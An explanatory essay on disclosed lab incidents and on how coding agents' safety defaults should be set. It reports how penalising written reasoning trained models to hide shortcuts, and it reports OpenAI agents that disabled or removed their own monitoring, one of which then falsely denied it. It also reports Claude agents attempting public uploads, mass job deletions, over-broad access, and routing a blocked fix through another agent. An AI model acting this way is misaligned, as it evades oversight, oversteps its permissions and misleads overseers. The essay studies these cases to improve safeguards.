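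Most current models write out their reasoning before they act, and this reasoning often shows when a model is about to take a shortcut. In 2025, OpenAI found that a second model could catch misbehaviour by reading this reasoning, but that strong penalties for what a model writes in its reasoning can teach it to hide its intent while it continues to misbehave. Developers who want the reasoning to stay informative therefore base rewards only on the model's actions and answers.

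Penalising a model for detected shortcuts can backfire by training it to hide them. Suppose an honest attempt succeeds 60% of the time and earns one point, for an average of 0.6. A shortcut always earns the point but loses it if a monitor detects it. If the monitor detects 90% of the shortcuts that the model mentions and 20% of those it doesn't, a shortcut earns an average of 0.1 points when the model mentions it and 0.8 when it doesn't. Training would therefore favour unmentioned shortcuts over both mentioned ones and honest work.

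*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) makes the same argument about safety rules. If breaking a rule earns more reward than following it, even after penalties, training can favour violations that the monitor misses. More training can make the model better at evading the monitor. Baum's analysis concerns incentives and doesn't measure how quickly this happens, but an accident at Google provides some numbers.

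### Google's accidental penalty

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, disclosed on 13 October that one of Google's training runs had accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's full safety report, quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent during training, while features of the model's solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

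For every 100 shortcuts the model took at the start, it mentioned about 89 and left 11 unmentioned. If the total grew by 26%, the 126 shortcuts at the end would include about 80 that it mentioned and 46 that it didn't. Unmentioned shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, while mentioned ones fell by about a tenth. The 61% figure describes how often certain words appeared, so someone who tracked only those words would have wrongly thought the problem was shrinking.

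In a comparable run where the penalty wasn't based on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall. But this was a small run that did not contribute to any released model, and the effect could be larger or smaller elsewhere. Google gives the case as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. It measured the effect by analysing an existing run, and it isn't clear from the quoted passage how anyone first noticed the mistake.

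### Similar errors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic disclosed a similar error in April 2026. In about 8% of Mythos Preview's attempts at tasks during reinforcement learning, the code that calculated the reward had access to the model's written reasoning. The affected tasks were operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and maths problems. The same error had affected the earlier models Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic doesn't know how much the error changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, but thinks it may have affected the model's ability to keep secrets. Its account doesn't explain how staff discovered the error.

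Anthropic had made this kind of error before. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes one that exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's training samples, mostly near the end of training. Opus 4's reasoning was also exposed, apparently because Anthropic had not clearly decided whether to avoid this, so a check would have had no settled rule to enforce.

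Redwood, an AI safety research group, guesses that many teams at Anthropic were building training tasks, that each team could make the error separately, and that nobody was responsible for checking all the tasks. Redwood calls this wild speculation, but it is consistent with the error affecting only some kinds of task.

The larger error should have been easy to find. Redwood suggests that someone could have inspected exactly what the reward code received in 100 random attempts. At an error rate of 8%, about eight of them would have shown the problem, and the chance of seeing none is 0.92^100, or about 1 in 4,000. Even at a rate of 0.01%, the smaller error would have had only about a 1% chance of appearing in that sample, and a 95% chance of finding it would have required about 30,000 samples. Automatic checks on every attempt are much better suited to rare errors.

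Redwood also proposes an automatic test that changes only the written reasoning and checks whether the reward changes. It estimates that noticing the larger error would have taken someone a few hours, and building a fairly reliable check a couple of person-weeks. These are an outsider's estimates, and Redwood acknowledges that such an error is harder to catch before the first affected model has been trained.

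Anthropic already checked training tasks for faults before using them. It found and fixed many problems this way but missed others, and it had not measured how well the checks worked.

OpenAI found its version of the error by building an automatic detector and applying it to past training runs. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* reports that some of the models OpenAI used as graders had access to the written reasoning of the models they were scoring. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader graded 1.5% of attempts.

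OpenAI concluded this probably did little damage. Letting the graders see the reasoning had no easily measured effect on their scores, and a test of how well the reasoning reveals a model's behaviour gave similar results throughout the affected training. OpenAI also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant, another affected model, and its result on that test didn't change. Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed, judging that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the error would otherwise have caused.

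The remaining concern is rare statements. If a model mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the affected attempts and the grader marked it down each time, the model might learn to stop mentioning the goal. This would involve only about 15 attempts in every million, too few to change the averages OpenAI measured. Redwood thinks this kind of outcome is unlikely, at perhaps 3%, but it would mean OpenAI had lost evidence that something was wrong with the model.

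OpenAI's detector can also find the same mistake in future runs, whichever team makes it. But it detects only this kind of error, and models can learn to hide their reasoning in other ways. Redwood mentions training on older models' outputs, for example, and thinks it could easily matter more than the small amount of accidental grading.

### Two agents that weakened their own monitoring

Laboratories also monitor the agents that their staff use, and those agents often work in the codebase that contains the monitoring. On 20 October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which an agent weakened this monitoring. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that both happened during internal coding tasks and that OpenAI did not consider them its most severe incidents.

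ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes the first case, which OpenAI dates to 3 October. An agent working on a repair had earlier been told not to send messages while it searched the company's chat history, and it treated this as a reason to turn off automatic alerts to the security team. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled safety guardrails, and then lied about it*, the agent ran on GPT-6.1 Sol.

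OpenAI discovered the second case on 6 October. An agent had to move a program to a new system and make it match a reference version. It removed the program's connection to the monitoring system to make the two match, then falsely told the user that it had not.

Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards, but took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. OpenAI says this could be "benign" over-persistence, in which an agent pursues its task too stubbornly, but that it doesn't yet have a satisfying explanation. The false denial is harder to explain as stubbornness, because the agent could have finished the job and still told the truth. OpenAI is making its monitoring harder to disable and developing tests for whether models tend to evade it.

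### Whether such a monitor is really on by default

Both monitors were on by default, but the agents had enough access to weaken or remove them.

A monitor that an agent can turn off will usually still record accidents, such as deleting the wrong folder, because the agent has no reason to touch the monitor, but an agent trying to avoid detection can disable it. If OpenAI's benign explanation is right, ordinary maintenance by an agent can also end the monitoring, since one of its two agents stopped the alerts and the other removed the monitor without trying to avoid detection.

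The company may not notice that an agent has removed a monitor, because a working monitor also sends no alerts when nothing is wrong. Asking the agent is not a reliable way to find out, as the false denial shows.

Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, argues that monitoring helps against an untrustworthy agent only if the agent can't interfere with it. Rein, who works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and their risks, wants companies to protect the systems that record and display agents' work as critical security infrastructure. For an agent that edits company code, permissions therefore matter more than whether monitoring is on by default.

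Rein also notes that current models are fairly bad at concealing misbehaviour, and that recent incidents left plenty of evidence in logs and written reasoning. In another OpenAI case that Rein cites, the monitoring system flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later, but the agent kept running for another two and a half hours.

Anthropic, like OpenAI, has this weakness. It acknowledged in April that there were simple ways to disable its internal monitoring, and that the monitoring didn't cover some uses of agents. It thought Mythos Preview was unlikely to exploit these gaps competently unless something in its prompt described them, and left the details out of the public report to keep them out of future models' training data. Withholding the details may have been adequate for Mythos Preview, but it will give less protection as models get better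 at finding such gaps themselves.

### What Anthropic's own staff start with

Anthropic said in May 2026 that its developers routinely give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which the company would have refused a year earlier. By August, auto mode was the default for all use of Claude Code inside the company. Anthropic describes three actions that it stopped:

- When an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site.
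- In a long session, Claude tried to stop programs across about 2,000 units of the company's computing system, and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips.
- A user asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and it chose a role with full control of the cloud account.

All three were serious, and in the first and third cases Claude was trying to do roughly what the user had asked. But Anthropic chose these examples and doesn't say how many similar actions auto mode missed. It mentions two incidents in its April report in which Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of jobs on a shared group of computers.

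Auto mode reviews actions as they happen, and other checks apply before an agent's code becomes part of Anthropic's products or internal systems. Clinton reports in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that Claude now writes about 80% of the code the company adds, and that engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. People can no longer review all of it closely, so several AI reviewers automatically examine each proposed change, each looking for a different kind of problem. Some codebases still require strict human approval.

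New AI code reviewers at Anthropic start in "shadow mode", where they post comments and a human decides whether to approve the change. The company also tries to get malicious changes past them. Once a reviewer can approve changes itself, people check a sample of its approvals and sample more heavily from riskier code. Anthropic logs every approval and every action an agent takes.

Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, says that these automatic reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Claude's website. That is a useful result for checks that run on every change, but the estimate covers only known bugs, and the reviewers may do better or worse on new ones.

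One of Clinton's examples shows why an agent's permissions need to cover what it can ask other agents to do. Anthropic has an agent that investigates faults and can write a fix but cannot release it. After a model upgrade, this agent used the company's chat system to ask another Claude agent, which could write code, to push the fix. A required human review stopped the change.

### METR's less favourable view

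Clinton describes which checks exist but says little about how often Anthropic's monitoring would catch an agent that was deliberately doing harm. METR considered that question in October 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tentatively agreed that the risk was low. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would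 detect a higher risk.

METR based its fairly brief review only on Anthropic's internal report, so it did not test the monitoring for it. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed passages but did neither. Outsiders can't check the withheld examples. However, METR had seen more than the public and came to a less favourable view, which is a reason to be cautious about Anthropic's published results.

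Anthropic's April report shows how monitoring can run as intended and still fail. Anthropic's system discarded about 95% of the initial flags from one of its main monitors and sent a researcher about 30 summaries a week. The monitor flagged both mass deletions of computing jobs, but neither reached a person through this system, probably because the later filtering concentrated on other kinds of risk. A company that measured only how much of its agents' work the monitor read would have counted both incidents as covered.

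Anthropic is not unusual in this respect. METR also found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal monitoring during a pilot exercise, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

### Three ways to set up a check

A laboratory can build a check into the shared code so that every run inherits it, or ask each team to add the check to its own work. It can also require a second person's approval before anyone removes a check. The table compares these designs.

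| Design | If nobody does anything | Most likely failure | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every run inherits the check | The check runs | A mistake in the shared check affects everyone | Automatic review of every code change at Anthropic |
| Each team adds the check | The check doesn't run | A team forgets or has never heard of it | A project's instruction to run a security review |
| A second person must approve removal | A check already in place stays | The approver misses what the change would do | Human approval for changes to critical code |

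Asking each team to add a check becomes less reliable as the number of teams grows. If 20 teams each have a 95% chance of adding it correctly, the chance that all 20 do so is 36%. This design makes sense for checks that only a few teams need, or that depend on details only the team knows. It is a poor way to keep written reasoning out of the reward, because the rule is the same for every team and a single omission can affect a released model.

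An inherited check also covers teams that have never thought about the problem, and engineers can correct it once for everyone. But a gap in the check affects every run that uses it, and teams may stop looking for the problem because they assume the shared code handles it. Someone has to test the check regularly, for example by deliberately exposing the reasoning in a small run and confirming that the check detects the exposure.

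According to Clinton, Anthropic's security team started by using a file to instruct Claude to run a security review before proposing a change. An instruction like this works only in projects that include it, and only if Claude follows it. The company put its mandatory review at a later stage that the code must pass through regardless of the project's instructions.

Neither design prevents someone from removing a check later. The second person's approval is meant to do that, and it could have stopped both of OpenAI's agents, but only if it was required specifically for changes to monitoring. Neither agent's task was about monitoring (one was repairing something and the other was moving a program), so an approver who saw only a long list of code changes could easily have missed the change to monitoring. A separate request labelled "this change turns off security alerts" would have been much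 harder to miss.

The second approver also has to be a person. If any second account can approve a request, one agent can ask another to approve it, much as Anthropic's fault-finding agent asked another agent to push its correction. Requests need to be rare, because approval fatigue can affect this person too.

Anthropic used a stricter design in the first version of Cowork, its product for office work. According to Anthropic, no part of the system had permission to let the agent out of its virtual machine, so neither a persuasive agent nor a tired user could get an exception. A laboratory can set some limits on its agents this way, but it can't make a monitor impossible to change or turn off, because engineers have to update it as models change and sometimes disable it quickly when a fault in it blocks everyone's work.

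## How to choose a default: criteria, rules and a worked calculation

Whoever sets a default in a laboratory's build pipeline, or in a coding agent that anyone can install, decides what happens to everyone who doesn't choose a setting. They could instead require each person to choose. Economists have worked out when each approach is better for retirement saving, and part of their reasoning applies to coding agents.

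### When people should have to choose

*Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (Carroll, Choi and colleagues, 2009) models an employee whose default contribution rate is wrong for them. Changing the rate takes more effort in a busy week than in a quiet one, so it can make sense to wait. But the employee loses something each week at the wrong rate, and people who procrastinate wait too long. The weekly loss grows with the square of the distance between the default and the right rate, so doubling the distance quadruples the loss.

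Rearranged, their equation for a person's expected total cost is

total cost = average effort when the person switches + weekly loss × (1 − p) / p

where p is the chance of switching in any given week, and (1 − p) / p is the average number of weeks spent waiting.

Suppose the effort of switching is equally likely to cost anything from $2 to $14 each week, and staying at the wrong rate costs $2 a week. Someone who switches once the effort falls below $8 has a 50% chance of switching each week. On average, they spend $5 on effort and lose $2 while waiting, for a total of $7. A procrastinator who waits until the effort falls below $3.20 has a 10% chance of switching each week. On average, they spend $2.60 on effort and lose $18 while waiting, for a total of $20.60. Making everyone choose on the first day costs an average of $8 each, which is $1 more than the first person's total but $12.60 less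 than the procrastinator's.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that a default in the middle of the range is best when people have similar needs and procrastinate little. When people procrastinate a lot, requiring them to choose is best, even if their needs differ only slightly. When needs differ widely and procrastination is mild, the best default can be near one end of the range. People whose needs are far from it then switch immediately, whereas they might never get around to changing a default that was only moderately wrong for them. The best default is therefore not always the one that the fewest people change.

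The model assumes that people know what suits them better than the person setting the default does. This is reasonable for how much to save, since surveyed workers gave an average ideal rate of 14%, close to what many experts recommend. It is less reasonable for choosing investment funds, where Carroll and colleagues favour a default. Choosing permission settings is more like choosing a fund, because developers know how many interruptions they can stand, but few know how often an agent attempts something dangerous or how well each mode would catch it.

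Coding agents also differ from pensions because developers have a constant reason to change a safe default that interrupts them, and almost no reason to change an unsafe one that doesn't. The pension model also leaves out harm to other people, such as a colleague whose job the agent deletes.

### Adding up the cost of a default

A simple expression includes both the people who keep a default and the people who leave it:

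expected cost per user = (1 − s) × K + s × (E + W)

Here, s is the share of users who switch, K is the yearly loss to someone who keeps the default, E is the effort of switching, and W is the yearly loss under the setting people switch to. K and W include both accidents and time lost to interruptions.

Suppose a strict default costs $10 a year for each user who keeps it, but 40% of users spend $1 of effort to switch to a dangerous setting that costs $100. The average cost per user is $6 + $0.40 + $40, or $46.40. A milder default costs $20 for each user who keeps it, but only 5% switch to the same dangerous setting, so the average is about $24. The milder default costs about half as much on average, even though it costs twice as much for users who keep it.

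A strict default can also be the better choice if few people change it. Jupyter Notebook's password requirement annoyed many users, but only 3.3% of the servers in the later scan were unprotected.

### A calculation for 1,000 dangerous commands

The published figures for Claude Code allow a rough estimate of how many accidents each default would prevent. Suppose agents attempt 1,000 dangerous commands, 25% of them in bypass mode, where nothing stops them. At the catch rates from Anthropic's study, people would stop 13.6% of the other 750, or 102 commands, and automatic review would stop 89%, or about 668.

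| Default | Commands reviewed | Stopped | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask first | 750 | 102 | 898 |
| Automatic review, bypass use unchanged | 750 | 668 | 332 |
| Automatic review, half of bypass use moves over | 875 | 779 | 221 |

With automatic review and unchanged bypass use, 250 of the 332 commands that get through come from bypass mode. A perfect classifier would stop about 83 more commands, while moving half of the bypass use to automatic review would stop 111. Persuading these users to switch could therefore prevent more accidents than any improvement to the classifier.

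The totals rest on five assumptions:

- Bypass mode accounts for 25% of dangerous commands. The 25% is actually the share of interactive sessions that start in that mode. If those sessions ran longer and produced 40% of the dangerous commands, people would stop 82 and automatic review 534.
- Under the ask-first default, every dangerous command outside bypass mode leads to a prompt. If broad allow rules let a third of them run without one, people would stop 68. The figure for automatic review would not change, because auto mode suspends those rules.
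- The catch rates hold in ordinary work. If people caught 60%, as in Yan's experiment, they would stop 450. If automatic review caught only 83%, as in Anthropic's March test on real overeager actions, it would stop about 620.
- Agents attempt the same number of dangerous commands under either default. They may attempt more when nobody interrupts them, but the number in reviewed sessions would have to rise nearly eightfold before automatic review let more through than people did.
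- Every dangerous command does the same amount of harm.

Changing any one of the first four within these limits leaves automatic review ahead, though sometimes by a much smaller margin. Changing the fifth could reverse the result.

### Careful reviewers and rare disasters

The careful developer from the earlier example, who refuses 95% of dangerous commands, would let through 50 in 1,000 if the tool asked first, compared with 110 under automatic review. But if all other developers refused only 13.6%, about 93% of developers would have to be that careful for asking first to let through as few dangerous commands on average as automatic review.

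Rare, irreversible harm is a bigger problem for the calculation. Suppose 990 of the 1,000 commands would each do $100 of damage, and the other ten would each destroy a database worth $1 million. The classifier catches 89% of the ordinary commands but only five of the ten that would destroy a database. A developer who clicks through most prompts still notices nine of those ten, because deleting a database looks alarming.

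Automatic review would then stop 886 commands but let through about $5 million of damage. The inattentive developer would stop only 144 commands but let through about $1.1 million of damage. Nobody outside Anthropic can say which case is closer to the truth, because the company's study with paid testers reports a single catch rate, not broken down by how much harm a command would do.

Even if the classifier also caught 89% of the disasters, the chance of stopping all ten would be only about 31%, assuming each miss is independent. Better protection would make the disaster impossible or reversible, for example by keeping a backup the agent can't reach. Anthropic has also made some rules stricter. It designed the classifier never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside address, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. But the classifier still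 has to recognise the action.

### Four possible defaults

Asking first makes most sense when only the user knows the answer, such as which of two jobs to cancel. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with partner agencies abroad, recommends human approval for actions that have a high impact or are hard to reverse, including deleting critical records. It also recommends that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need approval. A tool that asks before every command uses up the attention users need for those few decisions, and it leads some users to switch to bypass mode. Asking is therefore a good default only for a short list of actions.

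Automatic review avoids reviewer fatigue and gives people little reason to turn it off. The same guidance recommends using a second agent to check new tasks against policy before they run, although it warns against relying on any single mechanism. The main weakness is that every user has the same classifier, so an attacker who finds a way past it can use that method against everyone until the vendor fixes the flaw, whereas a trick that fools one inattentive developer may not fool another.

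A sandbox that is on by default limits the damage even when the user and the classifier both misjudge a command. It also suits a single default because most projects need access to similar things, namely their own files and a few common package sources. The objection is that it breaks legitimate work. Suppose, in the calculation, that a sandbox stops half of the dangerous commands that automatic review misses, which raises the combined catch rate from 89% to 94.5%. If broken downloads also cause another 44 of the 1,000 commands to be run in a mode without any protection, the gain disappears.

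If the sandbox stayed on when users turned off the reviews, and also stopped half of the dangerous commands in bypass mode, the total would rise from 668 to 834. The "half" is a guess, but the comparison is a strong reason to give the sandbox and the reviews separate switches. Codex's full-access option turns off the sandbox and the approvals together, so a user who only wants fewer interruptions can lose both.

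Requiring users to choose at setup lets them pick the setting that suits them and prevents procrastination. At the company that Carroll and colleagues studied, only 5% of new employees failed to return the pension form, even though there was no penalty. It probably helped that the form came in a packet with legally required ones. Even a required choice needs a default for people who don't answer, and this company treated them as having declined.

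New users of a coding agent would have to choose settings they know little about before they had seen the agent work. Many would probably postpone the decision, as Yan's participants did when they set most of their rules to "ask". The setup screen could instead include a factual question the user can answer, such as "Can this computer reach systems that your customers use?", and the answer could determine the settings. CISA and its partners suggest a similar approach for software in general, with ready-made templates for organisations that accept different levels of risk.

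Vendors could also make the safer setting easier to adopt without making it the default. Carroll and colleagues describe pension plans that sent workers a card with a contribution rate and investments already filled in, which they only had to sign and post. This raised participation by 10 to 25 percentage points. A one-click sandbox with sensible limits might likewise raise adoption among developers who have never got round to setting one up.

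For most developers, the best default is probably a sandbox with access to common package sources, automatic review of requests to go beyond it, and a prompt asking the developer to approve a few irreversible actions. The evidence for the separate parts is better than the evidence for the combination, which depends on the sandbox rarely breaking ordinary work.

### Beginners, companies and unattended runs

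Vendors can also set different defaults for different groups. Beginners are the least able to judge a command, so they benefit most from limits that don't depend on their judgement. The Australian guidance recommends "graduated autonomy", in which an agent starts with narrow access and gains more as people learn how it behaves. Wider access should depend on the agent's record rather than on how often the user approves its actions, since a user who approves everything may be tired.

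In guidance published on 1 May, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) advised organisations to limit agents to low-risk tasks. A newly installed Claude Code goes well beyond that, because commands that pass review run with the developer's access to the machine.

A required choice is more suitable for companies. An administrator knows which systems matter most, can take weeks to decide, and decides once for hundreds of people. Anthropic already lets administrators set a default mode for the whole organisation or turn auto mode off. But a single setting can be unsuitable for a large company, because the team that runs payroll needs tighter limits than a team building a demo. Administrators should be able to set defaults for each project.

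The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends that, by default, agents stop when uncertain and refer the case to a person. When nobody is there to answer, as in an unattended overnight run, this means refusing the uncertain action, continuing with any work that doesn't depend on it, and leaving the question for the morning. The Centre also recommends running agents where they can't write to their logs, and holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it.

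An agent that stops at one in the morning may get nothing more done that night, which tempts developers to give it full access. It is safer to approve in advance the few actions the job will need, and a sandbox reduces the damage from a mistake in that list.

### What governments require or recommend

Most rules that mention defaults come from ordinary software security. In October 2023, CISA and 17 American and foreign partners updated their joint guide for software makers, which also covers AI software. They define a product as "secure by default" if it is safe to use with little or no configuration and its security features cost nothing extra. They recommend logging security events by default and making users set a strong password during installation, so that products don't ship with a shared one.

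They also want vendors to replace "hardening guides", which explain how to make a product safe, with "loosening guides", which explain the risk of each step away from a safe default. Users who never read the guide would then remain protected rather than exposed. MongoDB's security checklist for locked-out users was similar. A coding agent's loosening guide would appear when the user tries to turn off the sandbox and explain what a command could do outside it.

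The guide is non-binding advice, and CISA has moved its announcement of the guide to an archive of material that may not reflect current policy. The best evidence for the guide's main recommendation is still the scan of 25 applications, in which far fewer servers were unprotected when the default was safe.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires products to have a secure default configuration and to let users restore their original state. A manufacturer and a business customer can agree on a different configuration for a tailor-made product. The Act covers most hardware and software sold in the EU that connects to a device or network, so it probably covers commercial coding agents that people install. Under the text adopted in 2024, the main duties apply from 11 December 2027.

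Under the Act, the duty depends on the manufacturer's own assessment of the product's risks. A vendor could therefore argue that automatic review is secure enough without a sandbox, and regulators would have to decide whether that is true. It is too early to have evidence of the Act's effect. The Act applies much more widely than the AI Act's logging duties, which cover only high-risk systems.

Britain's rule is narrower and easier to enforce. Since 29 April 2024, makers of consumer devices that connect to the internet or a home network, such as cameras and televisions, have not been allowed to give them all the same default password. Each device needs its own password, or the user must set one. An inspector can check this by comparing two units of the same product. The rule doesn't cover coding agents, but a similar rule could, for example, ban agents that let a downloaded project's settings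 start them in bypass mode. The password rule's effect on actual attacks is hard to isolate, because many older devices remain in use and vendors sell the same models in countries with different laws.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the nearest thing to a common rule for defaults inside laboratories. Six American AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed it on 29 September 2026, and its commitments are voluntary (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls in place by 31 January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). They also aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

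Those standards could cover the failures that laboratories have already disclosed. For example, they could require an automatic check that reward code can't read a model's written reasoning, and separate human approval before any person or agent turns off monitoring. An auditor could test both. But Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company could meet all its deadlines before anyone outside it knows whether its controls work.

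### Who sets the default, and for whom

Even a default that prevents accidents can be objectionable if it serves the person who set it at the user's expense. *Options to design more ethical and still successful default nudges* (Lemken, 2021) reviews 61 studies of defaults and the ethical debate about them. The two main objections are that a default can leave some people worse off and that it can weaken their ability to decide for themselves. Requiring users to choose can reduce both problems, but new users of coding agents know too little to choose well.

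Vendors set most of these defaults, and they also profit when an agent works for longer. Automatic review can still be a good default, since it saves users time and may reduce accidents. But to justify it, a vendor should need more evidence than the fact that users kept the setting. People keep many defaults that don't serve them, and some studies in Lemken's review found that a default can change what people prefer even after it is removed. If most users say next year that they like auto mode, some of them may just have got used to it.

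It seems developers can explain a default's purpose without making it much less effective, since Lemken found that defaults worked about as well when people knew their purpose as when they didn't. Anthropic notified users when it changed the default mode and published its reasons and test results. The notice would disclose more if it included the most important limitation, which is that auto mode let through 11% of clearly dangerous commands in Anthropic's own test. Users who handle customers' data could then decide whether that was good enough for their work.

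The user's agreement isn't enough, though, when other people could be harmed. A developer can choose to risk losing an afternoon's work, but can't consent on behalf of a patient whose medical record might leak. An employer is therefore entitled to set limits that its developers can't loosen, and a law can set such limits for employers. There is less reason to stop a hobbyist from turning off the protections on a spare computer that holds nothing of value.

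CISA and its partners ask vendors to report how their security settings perform in the field and to include anonymised data that outside researchers can use. Anthropic published the share of sessions that start in bypass mode, which made the calculation in this section possible. OpenAI hasn't published the share of Codex users with full access, so outsiders can't do the same calculation for Codex.
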